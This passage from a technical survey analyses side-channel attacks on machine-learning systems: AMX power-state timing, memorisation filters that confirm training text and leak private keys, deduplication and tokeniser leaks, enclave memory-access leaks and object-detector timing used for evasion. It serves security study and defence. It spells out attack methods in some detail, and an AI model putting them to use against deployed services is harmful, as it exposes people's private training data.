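They also argue that a model would still reveal which of its sub-networks it needed even if it ran all of them on every input. This is hard to accept, because if every sub-network does real matrix work in the same order for every input, AMX has the same history each time and the attacker's instruction can't reveal which sub-networks were needed. One of their own proposed defences, inserting dummy AMX instructions to even out the paths, could only work for this reason.

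The AMX signal is useful mainly when the model's response time is padded. Kalyanapu and colleagues show that a transformer's total running time differed by about 500,000 cycles between members and non-members. Waking AMX once takes at most 20,000 cycles, so most of the difference probably comes from layers that the early exit skipped. Without padding, an attacker who can time the replies would do better to use this larger difference.

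### What GATEBLEED inferred

The abstract of *GATEBLEED* puts an 81% result and a 99% result in the same sentence about membership inference, but they measure different things.

| What the attacker inferred | Model | Accuracy | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the network exited early | Six-layer image network | 99.72% | 99.99% | 0.54% |
| Whether the network exited early | 24-layer transformer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
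| Whether the input was in the training set | 24-layer transformer | 81% | 78% | 16% |

The 99.72% figure comes from 20,000 trials on a network that recognises handwritten digits. It measures how well the attacker can tell which path the network took, not whether a digit was in the training set. The attack worked better when the early exit skipped more layers, with an AUC of 1.0 for four layers, above 0.997 for three and 0.85 for two.

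Only the 81% result is for membership inference. In that experiment, the transformer stopped after 12 of its 24 layers if its confidence was high enough. The attack identified the exit perfectly, so its errors in inferring membership probably arose because the model stopped early for only about 78% of members and also for about 16% of non-members.

Kalyanapu and colleagues don't give a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, but their figures imply an upper limit on it. If the attacker learns only whether the network exited early, they can't tell one early exit from another. They can reduce false positives only by labelling a random fraction of early exits as members, which reduces true positives in the same proportion. Members were 4.9 times as likely as non-members to exit early, so the attack would find at most 4.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 0.5% at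 a rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would find 1% and 0.1%.

If the attack were applied as published to 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training set, it would flag 780 members and 15,840 non-members, so fewer than 5% of the people flagged would be members. A network with more exits would let the attacker distinguish more levels of confidence, and the rarest levels might be stronger evidence.

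Kalyanapu and colleagues report a precision of 0.89, meaning that 89% of the inputs flagged as members were members. This figure also needs explaining. With equal numbers of members and non-members, true and false positive rates of 78% and 16% give a precision of 0.83. A precision of 0.89 would require about 62% of the test inputs to be members.

A larger doubt is whether a realistic model would show such a wide gap between members and non-members. The early-exit transformer has the same dimensions as one the team trained on only 784 English sentences for a separate experiment. A 24-layer network can easily memorise such a small set. If the membership experiment used similar data, its 62-point difference in early exits is probably much larger than a model trained on millions of examples would show. Li and colleagues used larger datasets and got only a 9-point improvement in the case they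 highlight, although they were adding exit depth to an attack that already worked.

### Which expert the model used

The 784-sentence experiment used a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input or token through only some of its sub-networks. The choice of expert depends on the input, so someone who can observe that choice learns something about what another user sent. The choice may also depend on confidence, but the experiment did not test membership inference.

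Kalyanapu and colleagues built a model with two experts and used one at a time. They gave the larger expert 24 layers and varied the smaller from 10 to 22. The deeper expert keeps AMX busy for longer, and the attacker tries to tell from the unit's behaviour which expert ran.

| Difference in depth | Accuracy | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |
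| 7 layers | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| 6 layers | 96% | 95% | 3% |
| 5 layers | 90% | 86% | 6% |
| 4 layers | 82% | 74% | 10% |
| 3 layers | 69% | 62% | 25% |
| 2 layers | 46% | 40% | 48% |

The attack is perfectly accurate when one expert is at least eight layers deeper than the other, and no better than chance when the difference is two. However, the large mixture-of-experts models in common use mostly have experts of equal size. *GATEBLEED* describes its model as following Mixtral, an open language model, although Mixtral's experts are all the same size and each is part of a single layer, not a stack of 10 to 24 layers. The experiment supports a warning about designs with unequal experts, which some researchers have proposed to save computation, but it gives no evidence that timing AMX would reveal which of Mixtral's experts handled a token.

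Kalyanapu and colleagues also searched popular machine-learning libraries for code where a branch determines whether a matrix multiplication runs. They found more than a dozen candidates, including expert routing in Hugging Face's Transformers library and in Microsoft's DeepSpeed. The attack requires such a branch, but how much the branch leaks depends on how differently its two paths use AMX and, for membership inference, on how much members and non-members differ in which path they take.

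Many models have no such branch. *TranScope*, published a year later by Kalyanapu and colleagues, points out that standard versions of BERT, GPT and vision transformers run every layer for every input. GATEBLEED has nothing to observe in these models. The running time of a network without early exits can still vary, as PyTorch's max-pooling code shows, but it then depends on the content of the input and not necessarily on the model's confidence.

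### What it costs to close the AMX leak

Kalyanapu and colleagues reported the problem to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. In June 2024, Lenovo released server firmware version 3.20, which the team says mitigates the most critical variants, those that rely on the deeper power-saving stages. These stages produce the longest delays, so removing them makes the remaining signal much smaller, but the update doesn't remove every stage.

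A complete fix has to make the unit's response independent of what the previous program did. One way is to hold AMX in a single power state. Another is for the operating system to reset the unit whenever it switches between programs, so that each one starts with AMX powered down. The team measured what both would cost:

| Fix | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully awake | 12% | None |
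| Hold it in the lightest power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it in the next stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Hold it in the deepest stage | None | 35% |
| Reset at each switch, under 10 switches a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset at each switch, about 1,000 a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Kalyanapu and colleagues consider resetting the most practical option, and it adds the least overhead on a server that rarely switches. It is least attractive on a busy machine shared by many customers, where a co-resident attacker is also most likely to be. On such a machine, keeping AMX powered on would use about as much power as resetting it, without the 30% slowdown.

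Making the model run the same operations for every input can add far more overhead. A mixture of experts that normally uses 2 of its 16 experts could take eight times as long if it ran all 16. Compilers could instead insert dummy AMX instructions only in the branches that leak, but the team did not report the overhead.

With a fixed power state or a reset, an early exit still takes less time than a full run, so a remote client could time the replies, as Li and colleagues did. A service worried about membership inference would need to deal with both the power state and the reply time. *GATEBLEED* also dismisses differentially private training as a defence, which is doubtful because differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the trained weights by any route.

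### Hardware counters and energy readings

Hardware counters give more detail about a run than its total time does, so an attacker might be able to use them to tell members from non-members even in a network that always runs every layer.

Srivastava, Menon, Das and Basu tried membership inference on graphics processors in GhostTrace, presented at the hardware-security conference HOST in 2026. Sanjaya and Mishra describe it as using the processor's performance counters to classify members, without the model's outputs or internal parameters. Kalyanapu and colleagues say that it works on convolutional networks and vision transformers, doesn't require early exits and needs only one run per input, but that the attacker has to be on the same machine as the model.

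Kalyanapu and colleagues also report that GhostTrace is less accurate than their own TranScope, and attribute this to graphics processors exposing fewer counters. This doesn't show which is better at membership inference, because TranScope's main tests only distinguish familiar kinds of input from unfamiliar ones, such as film reviews from random words.

The main practical obstacle is probably getting permission to read the counters. *NVBleed* (2025) explains that programs read NVIDIA's counters through a profiling interface called CUPTI. NVIDIA's drivers normally restrict this access to administrators, so an ordinary cloud customer would need a machine whose owner had relaxed that setting. The restriction doesn't matter for an auditor who runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

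On phones, the corresponding signal is energy use. A network that exits early or skips parts for easy inputs does less work, so it uses less energy as well as less time. Ehsan, Niu and Zhang studied this in a 2026 workshop paper on energy-efficient agents for mobile devices. Sanjaya and Mishra write that early exits, adaptive pruning and dynamic routing in these agents gave members and non-members different energy patterns, which software could read through Android's standard kernel interfaces, without the probes that their own attack needed.

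The app that takes the readings needs no special privileges and only has to be on the same phone as the model. Persuading someone to install an app is often easier than getting a program onto a particular core of a cloud server. But the attacker must also be able to add crafted samples to the training data before the developer trains the model. This is plausible for a system that learns from many users' contributions. This requirement rules out most models that a company trains on its own records, including the hospital models for which membership is most sensitive.

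## Training data revealed by filters, vocabularies and training code

A deployed model is usually part of a larger system, in which other programs remove duplicates from the training data, split text into tokens, block copied text and reject suspicious queries. Some of these programs are built from the training data or compare text with it, so their behaviour can reveal what the data contained, regardless of the network's confidence scores.

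Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, attacked four such components:

| Component | What the attacker sends | What changes | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of duplicates | A mislabelled copy of an example, added before training | Whether the model learns the wrong label | Whether the original was in the training data |
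| Tokeniser | A long prompt padded with one repeated string | Whether the model can still use the start of the prompt | Whether the string is a single token |
| Filter on memorised output | A prompt that should make the model produce a chosen text | Whether the text appears | Whether the text is in the training data |
| Filter on queries | An input that another user may have sent | Whether the service rejects it | Whether someone sent it before |

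An attacker can read all four signals from the system's answers, without timing responses or having access to the machine. Debenedetti and colleagues still call these query-only attacks on the whole system side channels, because the leak comes from an auxiliary component rather than the model itself. They compare this to encryption, where an attacker may be able to break a secure cipher if the server around it returns informative error messages. They use the term only when the component reveals significantly more than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone.

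### A filter that confirms what it blocks

Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, so some services check the output before showing it. In the simplest design, a filter replaces any token that would complete a sequence of tokens of a certain length that appears in the training data.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its letters and blocks every seven-word run that appears in them. An attacker wants to know why Mrs Hale was in hospital. They write "Mrs Hale was admitted with acute asthma" many times in one prompt, leave the last word off the final copy, and let the model continue. A capable model will almost always copy the pattern. The attacker then tries other illnesses:

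| Illness in the prompt | Model's next word | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Asthma | The sentence is not in the letters |
| Appendicitis | Appendicitis | The sentence is not in the letters |
| Pancreatitis | Something else | The filter probably blocked the sentence |

If the filter works as designed, the conclusions about asthma and appendicitis are certain. The conclusion about pancreatitis is slightly less certain, because the model might have failed to copy the word for some other reason. If users can switch the filter off, the attacker can check by running the same prompt with and without it. Debenedetti and colleagues treat a difference between the two answers as proof of membership, but this assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. If it samples at random, the answers could differ by chance.

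They also showed that an attacker could use such a filter to extract long secrets. They simulated one for GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's records. The models had not trained on these keys, so anything the attack recovered came from the filter. The attack started from the standard first line of a key file and guessed one token at a time. It tested each guess with over 99.9% accuracy, but with more than 10,000 possible tokens, even a 0.1% error rate would leave about ten wrong candidates at every step. The attack discarded these once no next token fitted. It recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. The largest model leaked no more than the smallest, which had about a twentieth as many parameters.

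A more modest test targeted a real product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had a filter whose workings were not public. The team took code that programmers had added to a popular project at different dates and checked whether Copilot would produce it with the filter on. Copilot produced all the samples from after October 2021, which suggests that GitHub collected the training data around then. The attack also misclassified some older code as absent from the training data, so it was better at dating the whole collection than at judging one piece of code.

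### Duplicates that disappear together

Developers remove duplicates from training data partly because models are more likely to memorise repeated items. Some delete every copy and others keep one. Either way, whether one item is kept can depend on whether another was in the original dataset.

An attacker who can add images to a training set can test whether it already contains a particular photograph of a ship, provided the developer deletes all copies of any duplicated image. The attacker adds the same photograph labelled "frog". If the original is in the set, the developer deletes both. If the original is absent, the mislabelled copy remains and the model memorises it. High confidence after training that the ship is a frog therefore means the original was absent. This signal is much easier to detect than the one used in ordinary membership inference, because nothing else in training would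 lead the model to label that ship a frog.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 250 target images from CIFAR-10:

| Treatment of duplicates | Attack | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Shadow models, nothing inserted | 6.2% |
| Kept | One mislabelled copy inserted | 18.0% |
| All copies deleted | One mislabelled copy inserted | 99.6% |
| One exact copy kept | One mislabelled copy inserted | 45.6% |
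| One near-copy kept | Eight mislabelled near-copies inserted | 96.0% |

Inserting a mislabelled copy helps the attacker even when the developer keeps duplicates, so the fairest measure of the leak is the rise from 18.0% to 99.6%. The attack is weaker when the developer keeps one exact copy, because half the time that copy is the attacker's.

Near-copies get around this problem. The software treated two images as duplicates if their similarity score was at least 0.9. The attackers made eight images that each scored 0.9 against the target but only 0.81 against one another. The software kept all eight if the target was absent, but if the target was present, it grouped them all together and kept only one image.

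The attacker must already have the target image and must insert the copies before training, so the attack is not possible on most closed datasets. The leak is serious where outsiders can contribute data. Deduplication also breaks the usual proof of differential privacy, since one record can determine whether many others are removed. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates because they consider memorisation of repeated data a greater risk.

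### Defences that compare users

Some security filters look for similarities between users, which can reveal who else is using the system. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their changes to it. FoolsGold, for example, defends against colluding participants by giving less weight to updates that resemble one another. An attacker can join and train on photographs of a target. If the target is also taking part, the defence suppresses both updates, and the model doesn't improve on the attacker's photographs.

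This revealed with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for an attack that didn't use the defence. The comparison favoured the weaker attack, because its threshold came from the test runs. However, the experiment had only five ordinary participants, each with photographs mostly of one person. In a larger group, someone else's update might resemble the attacker's by chance.

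Query filters can reveal what other users have sent. Someone searching for an adversarial example usually submits many similar images, so one defence stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects new queries that are too close to an earlier one. It checks each query against those from all users because an attacker could otherwise spread similar images over several accounts. But this lets anyone submit an image and learn from a rejection that somebody has already sent it or something very similar. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images that users had sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, and classified every image correctly.

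This is a limited form of input recovery, since the attacker must already have a candidate image. The attacker may also get only one try, because the filter records the test query too.

### What a vocabulary reveals

Most language models use a tokeniser whose vocabulary was fitted to text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. A long, odd token therefore suggests that the string was common in the tokeniser's training text. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes the Reddit usernames "TheNitromeFan" and "SolidGoldMagikarp". A tokeniser fitted to medical records could reveal more sensitive strings.

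Even if a company keeps its vocabulary secret, an attacker can recover it from the limit on prompt length. Suppose the system silently drops all but the last 1,000 tokens of a prompt. The attacker states a fact, repeats a candidate string 750 times, and then asks for the fact. If the string is one token, everything fits and the model answers correctly. If it is two, the padding takes 1,500 tokens and pushes the fact out.

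Debenedetti and colleagues needed about 820 million queries to recover GPT-2's whole vocabulary this way. Finding out how it splits a particular text takes far fewer, about 30,000 queries per megabyte. A service that reports how many tokens it has charged for reveals similar information without this method.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) uses vocabularies for dataset inference. It tests five attacks and finds that larger datasets are generally easier to detect. Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary is only a partial defence and makes the tokeniser less efficient. The paper also finds distinctive tokens in the tokenisers of OpenAI and DeepSeek. These tokens make such attacks plausible for commercial models, but checking their accuracy would require knowing what the companies trained on.

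### Timing a known word

A vocabulary can also leak through running time. *Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models* (Ali, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) studied software that labels names, places and other items in text. A company might train such software on confidential documents and offer it as a redaction service.

The open-source language library spaCy keeps a table of strings. For each word, it looks up the first character, the last three characters, the lower-case form and the shape, which is a pattern such as "Xxxxx" for a capitalised word. If any of these is missing, spaCy adds it, which takes extra time. Words from the training text already have their entries, so they avoid this delay.

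The team generated 5,000 random passwords and trained spaCy to recognise 2,000 of them as secrets. They then timed its responses to those 2,000 and another 2,000, alternating between the two groups and sending each password on its own. In one version of the software, passwords used in training took 2.08 milliseconds on average and the others took 2.44. The AUC was at least 0.992 in every test, including those on the original models.

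The team's attack based on the model's confidence scores did much worse, with an AUC of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 on medical records. In a separate test with passwords, it did little better than guessing when the attacker didn't know the sentence around the password. The timing attack works without knowing that sentence.

However, the explanation for the timing gap is incomplete. spaCy adds a new word to its table the first time the word appears, so the gap should disappear on the second query, but the AUC was at least 0.82 on the second query and above 0.99 on the third. Ali and colleagues infer that some other component also handles unfamiliar words more slowly, but they don't identify it. Timing the same two sets of passwords on a model trained on neither would show how much of the gap came from training.

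The cause of the gap matters because a remote attacker has to repeat requests to average out network noise, and repetition would not help if only the first request for a new word were slow. By extrapolation from Vanderlinden and colleagues' measurements, detecting a gap of 0.36 milliseconds over the internet would take about 57 requests.

The test words may also have made the attack easier, because the new passwords had endings and shapes that were missing from the original table. An unfamiliar surname such as "Wilkinson" shares its ending and shape with many known words, so spaCy would have less to add and the timing gap would probably be smaller. SpaCy also adds words from queries, so a fast reply might mean that another customer had sent the word, not that it was in the training data.

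### Certain answers and probable ones

When a working output filter lets a text through, that single answer shows that the text isn't in its records. Timing gives only a probability, because running times for members and non-members overlap. Even an AUC of 0.992 leaves considerable doubt. If both sets of times were normally distributed with the same spread, an attack with that AUC would find about 63% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 38% at 0.01%. The attack on deleted duplicates found 99.6% and 98.0% at the same two rates.

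Even when a filter follows a fixed rule, an attacker can't always be certain about both membership and non-membership. Debenedetti and colleagues also examined a defence that groups similar training examples and uses the size of each group to decide what to remove. They added ten copies of a target, so that the original would bring the group to the threshold of 11. A group of ten proved that the target was absent. But a group of 11 might contain a different similar image instead of the target, and only 70% of the targets that the attack identified as members were in the training data.

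### Memory accesses inside an enclave

In federated learning, the updates that participants send can reveal their training data. One remedy is to combine the updates inside a secure enclave, so that the server's owner sees only the total. The owner may still be able to observe which memory addresses the enclave uses.

*OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) shows how sparse updates leak information through the memory addresses an enclave accesses. To save bandwidth, participants often send only the weights that changed most, as a list of positions and values. The enclave adds each value to a running total stored at that position. It goes through every position in the same order when updates are full, but visits only the listed positions when they are sparse, so the addresses reveal which weights changed most for each participant.

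Those positions depend on the labels in the participant's data. An attacker who controls the server has the shared model and some labelled test data, so they can work out which weights each label would change most and compare them with the positions they observed. One simple measure divides the number of positions that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If a participant changed weights 3, 8, 15 and 20, and cancer images mainly change 3, 8, 15 and 31, the score is 3/5. A label that shares only one of its four positions would score 1/7.

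In one experiment, each participant had images from two of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and sent 1.25% of the weights. The attack identified the classes with about 90% accuracy or better. When participants sent only 0.3%, it almost always succeeded, because the few weights they sent were more distinctive. It did poorly on this dataset when they sent 10%. Recovering a participant's exact set of labels also became harder as the number of labels grew. Even with a perfect record of the positions, the attacker has to infer the labels statistically.

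The experiments appear to have given the attacker these positions directly instead of recording them from a running enclave. In one test, the attacker could see only which 64-byte cache lines were used, each holding 16 weights, and accuracy barely changed. Kato and colleagues conclude that a well-known weakness of Intel's SGX enclaves is enough for the attack, citing work in which the operating system triggers page faults. But page faults reveal only which 4-kilobyte page the enclave used, as Spielman, Oswald and colleagues explain in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025). A page holds 1,024 of these weights, so the network in the cache-line test would fit in about 61 pages.

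A privileged host can get more detail by interrupting the enclave after every instruction, which gives a noise-free sequence of page accesses. This could reveal how many changed weights are in each page, but *OLIVE* doesn't test whether that is enough to infer labels. Cache attacks can distinguish individual cache lines, but they are noisier. Spielman and colleagues say that Intel leaves it to developers to prevent memory accesses that depend on secrets.

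One way to do this is with an oblivious algorithm, whose memory accesses follow the same pattern for all inputs of the same length. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) developed this approach for several parties' data. Kato and colleagues describe one of its building blocks, a processor instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. Because the choice happens inside the processor, it doesn't change which code runs or which addresses the program uses.

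*OLIVE* applies the same principle to adding up sparse updates. It appends a zero for every position in the model, so that none is missing, and sorts all the entries by position using a fixed sequence of comparisons. It then adds neighbouring entries for the same position and sorts again to collect the totals. With 100 participants each sending 1% of about a million weights, this took a few seconds and was more than ten times as fast as a general-purpose method for hiding memory accesses.

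Later work still treats these leaks as a problem. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) cites sparse updates as an example of how combining data in an enclave can still be vulnerable. *TENNOR* (2026) addresses training itself, where sparse models and models that look up rows in large tables are especially exposed. It uses oblivious operations throughout sparse training, because protecting only the step that combines updates would leave accesses during training visible.

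## One leak in object detectors, used for adversarial examples and dataset inference

An object detector marks where things are in an image, for instance by drawing a box around each pedestrian. Biton and colleagues found that one step in a common kind of detector takes longer when the detector is more confident. They used this timing difference to hide objects from a detector and to infer whether a set of images was in its training data.

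### Why confidence changes the running time

The neural network in a detector such as YOLOv3 proposes thousands of boxes, each with a confidence score, and drops those that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates in three steps:

1. Move the box with the highest score to the output.
2. Compare it with every box still waiting, and delete those that overlap it by more than a set amount.
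3. Repeat until no boxes are left.

Each object takes one round, and each round goes through all the remaining boxes, so the time grows roughly with the number of objects times the number of boxes. In Biton and colleagues' tests, the network's own running time stayed the same regardless of how many objects an image contained.

Suppose 12 boxes around a pedestrian pass the threshold. Suppression keeps the best one and compares it with the other 11. If a slight change to the image pushes seven boxes below the threshold, only four comparisons remain, and suppression takes less time. The detector returns one box either way, so an attacker who sees only the output can't tell that the detector's confidence fell.

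The attacker tiles the image because a difference of seven comparisons is far too small to time. A 7×7 grid of the same pedestrian contains 49 objects and 588 boxes, and suppression makes 14,651 comparisons. With five boxes per pedestrian instead of 12, it makes 6,076. Tiling raises the difference from 7 comparisons to 8,575 because it multiplies both the objects and the boxes, while the network's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the image.

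### How well the time tracks the boxes

Biton and colleagues tested this on pictures of single objects. They took 1,500 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and cropped each object into its own picture when an image contained several. The Spearman correlation between the number of boxes and the suppression time, which would be 1 if both put the images in the same order, was 0.83 for single images, 0.86 for 3×3 grids and 0.90 for 7×7 grids. The improvement is modest, probably because they timed suppression directly on the machine, where there was little noise.

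A remote attacker can measure only the total response time, so Biton and colleagues estimated the network delay using black images of many sizes and subtracted it. They tested this with a web client and server connected through a VPN, and the correlations with the number of boxes were only slightly lower.

The evidence that execution time tracks confidence itself is weaker, because it comes from 12 images, each copied 140 times. The number of boxes probably also depends on other factors, such as the object's size. These factors matter little when an attacker compares slightly altered versions of one object, but they matter a lot when the attacker compares different photographs.

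### Hiding an object

In the evasion attack, the attacker sees the detector's labels and times its replies, but doesn't see its scores. They start from a cropped picture of the object and draw 20 random perturbations. They apply each one to the crop, tile the result and time the detector on it. Each perturbation j then gets a weight:

w_j = (t₀ − t_j) / Σ_k |t₀ − t_k|

Here t₀ is the time for the current crop and t_j the time with perturbation j. For example, if t₀ is 100 milliseconds and three perturbations give times of 90, 104 and 98, their weights are 0.625, −0.25 and 0.125. The attacker adds up the weighted perturbations, scales the sum to a fixed length and applies it to the crop. This moves the crop towards changes that made the detector faster and away from those that made it slower. The attacker repeats this until the detector misses the object.

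Biton and colleagues compared this search with a label-only version of the same algorithm on 280 COCO images. They measured the perturbation by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The timing search needed clearly smaller perturbations, although they report the results only as curves.

The paper uses its own label-only attack instead of an established one, and the attack is weak. It gives a perturbation a weight of +1/20 if the detector misses the object and −1/20 if it still finds it. At the start, the detector normally finds the object in all 20 variants, so every weight is the same and the search steps in a random direction until some variants go undetected. Established label-only attacks on classifiers avoid this problem by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies and moving towards the original.

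Biton and colleagues write that earlier black-box attacks on detectors relied on transfer, in which the attacker prepares the image on a surrogate model. But *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes an earlier attack, PRFA, that queried the target detector, so a stronger comparison may have been available.

Another result is probably better evidence that the timing helps. The detector didn't always find every copy of an object in the tiled and resized image, and the search needed a smaller perturbation when the detector found more copies at the start. Objects that a detector finds easily should, if anything, be harder to hide, so the extra copies probably helped by giving a clearer timing signal.

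The experiments don't show whether timing lets the search use fewer queries. Each round takes at least 21 timed queries, and Biton and colleagues compare perturbation sizes but not query counts. The two are linked because shorter steps produced smaller perturbations in a separate test on 100 images, and a search with shorter steps will usually need more rounds, and so more queries.

### Inferring a training set from slow runs

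The dataset inference attack uses only the running time, so it would work even if the service hid its labels and boxes. A detector is more confident about images it was trained on, so more boxes should pass the threshold and suppression should take longer.

Biton and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on 2,000 COCO images to detect people. They then tiled each of those images, and each of 2,000 others, in a 5×5 grid and timed the detector on them. Non-maximum suppression took at least 75 seconds for 6.8% of the training images and 2.9% of the others.

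This timing difference is almost useless for judging a single image. An attacker who called every slow image a member and every fast one a non-member would be right 52% of the time on a balanced test. Among 100,000 images of which 1,000 were members, the attacker would flag 68 members and about 2,870 non-members. A fast run is even less informative, since 93% of members and 97% of non-members are fast.

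A large set is different, because the slow runs add up. The attacker measures the share of slow runs in the set and checks whether it is closer to 6.8% or 2.9%. If the images are independent and both percentages are exactly right, the error rates are as follows:

| Images in the set | Slow runs expected if members | Slow runs expected if non-members | Non-member sets wrongly flagged | Member sets missed |
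|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 2.9% | 93% |
| 100 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 17% | 18% |
| 400 | 27 | 12 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 68 | 29 | under 0.1% | about 0.5% |

Biton and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the attack's false-positive rate instead of running the attack on separate target sets. They used a Chernoff bound, a general formula whose limit is valid but often far above the true rate. One of the three terms in their calculation falls below 1% only at about 4,850 images, so the bound makes the attack look much weaker than the table does.

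The table, however, depends on two percentages that may not hold elsewhere. Biton and colleagues chose the 75-second cut-off after looking at the same timings, which tends to exaggerate a difference. That can't explain the whole gap, which is nearly six times its standard error. But the training set was tiny, and the schedule allowed up to 192 passes through it. A detector trained on a hundred thousand images would probably memorise each one less.

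The non-members may also have been poorly chosen. Biton and colleagues write that every training image contained a person, but describe the non-members only as random COCO images left out of training. Just over half of COCO's training images contain a person. If the non-members were a random sample not filtered for people, a detector that had memorised nothing would still have produced slow runs on about 3.7% of them, compared with 6.8% of the members. That would explain most of the gap. The detector found something in only about 75% of the images, which is consistent with this explanation but also with a detector that misses many people.

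The attacker must also know the two percentages. Biton and colleagues assume that the attacker has some known members and some known non-members, drawn from the same source as the target set. In the experiment, the known members were the entire training set, and a real attacker who knew the entire training set would have nothing left to infer. An attacker with 200 known members would estimate the 6.8% with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, nearly half the gap between the two percentages.

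The requirement that all the images come from the same source is just as hard to meet. Suppression time depends heavily on how many objects are in the picture, so the detector will process photographs of crowds slowly and portraits of one person quickly, whether or not it trained on them. Biton and colleagues suggest that an attacker might ask about the images of a particular individual, but such images often come from the same few occasions, and 400 similar frames from one video contain much less evidence than 400 independent photographs.

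### What current detectors leak

Biton and colleagues presented their work in November 2023, five years after YOLOv3 appeared, and the code they tested was extremely slow. Few public services would let a request run for 75 seconds. Most other research on this step, some of it earlier, is about slowing it down rather than reading its timing, but the results of that research also give an idea of how much a newer detector could leak.

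In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) created a single perturbation that adds many non-existent objects to any image while keeping the real detections. The extra boxes overload non-maximum suppression. *Overload* (2023) describes an attack with the same aim on small devices. Both attacks exploit the dependence of suppression time on the number of boxes, as Biton and colleagues do, but they increase that number rather than observe it falling.

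*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attacks. One of them, Groundswell, raised the number of boxes entering suppression in YOLOv5 from 101 to about 19,000, but the time for the whole run rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes suppression time as constant up to a certain number of boxes and then growing with the square of the box count.

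If the time grows with the square of the number of boxes and 19,000 boxes add 26 milliseconds, then the 588 boxes from the tiled pedestrian add roughly 25 microseconds. Removing one box from each of the 49 copies would save about 4 microseconds, or nothing if the time is still constant at 588 boxes. Vanderlinden and colleagues could not detect differences below 25 microseconds in round trips over the internet, so a remote attacker would probably fail unless they could tile many more copies. Most detectors limit the number of usable copies by first shrinking the image to a fixed size. In a 640-pixel image, each cell of a 7×7 grid is only about 91 pixels wide.

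The leak is probably larger when non-maximum suppression runs on a CPU instead of a GPU. Gu and colleagues report that attacks on YOLOv5 could then cause delays of up to two seconds, while delays on YOLOv8 stayed under half a second because it passes at most 8,000 boxes to suppression.

*Latency NMS Attacks* tested published slowdown attacks in realistic deployments and found that later stages could tolerate the delays. This is less reassuring for the timing leak, since a delay can be harmless to a car's braking system and still long enough to measure. The paper also found that the attacks didn't transfer between models, but the evasion search doesn't need transfer because it queries the target itself.

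Some newer detectors have no suppression step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns to give one box per object and returns at most 300 detections. It also has an optional output stage that still uses suppression and is slightly more accurate. Some devices fall back to this stage automatically because they lack an operation that the default needs. Jocher and colleagues write that most YOLO detectors still rely on suppression.

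*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) timed three detectors that don't use suppression, including YOLO26, while flooding them with false detections. Their running times stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracker, a program that follows objects from one video frame to the next, slowed down because it had more detections to match. An attacker who already sees the detections would learn little from the tracker's time, since it depends on boxes that are in the output. Suppression time reveals more because it depends on the duplicates, which the output leaves out.

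### Closing the leak

Removing suppression closes this leak, and Biton and colleagues cite this as a security advantage of detectors that don't use it. Small differences in running time could remain. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that memory access and caching can vary with the input even when the number of operations is fixed.

A detector that keeps suppression could hide the leak by making suppression always take as long as its worst case. Biton and colleagues rejected this as impractical for the standard algorithm, because the worst case can take minutes or even hours. The survey nevertheless lists constant-time suppression among their defences, although they didn't build it. Random delays have a similar problem, because they would have to be about as large as the variation in suppression time to hide the leak.

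Limiting the number of boxes that enter suppression would greatly reduce the computation a constant-time version needs. With a limit of 1,000, the program could fill any empty places with dummy boxes and compare every pair, which takes about 500,000 comparisons per image. By the rough estimate above, current code on a graphics processor could do this in well under a millisecond. However, the limit might make the detector miss real objects in very crowded scenes.

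The limit has to apply before suppression. The widely used Ultralytics software keeps at most 300 detections by default, but Gu and colleagues point out that it applies this limit only after suppression, so it doesn't change the running time. The software also limits the number of boxes entering suppression to 30,000, but that is more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can send.

Wang and colleagues' defence against slowdown attacks wouldn't close the leak either. They train the detector to ignore perturbations that create false objects. On a small Jetson computer under attack, this brought the speed back up from 13 frames per second to 43. But the number of boxes around a real object still rises and falls with the detector's confidence.

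## Adversarial examples guided by timing or by a stolen architecture

The timing attack on object detectors works because the detector takes less time when it is less confident. Most networks have no step that behaves this way, but their running time may depend on the input for other reasons. An attacker can try to use this variation to guide the search for an adversarial example. A leak can also help indirectly by revealing the victim's architecture, meaning the types, sizes and order of its layers. The attacker can then build a surrogate model that is more like the victim and prepare adversarial examples on it.

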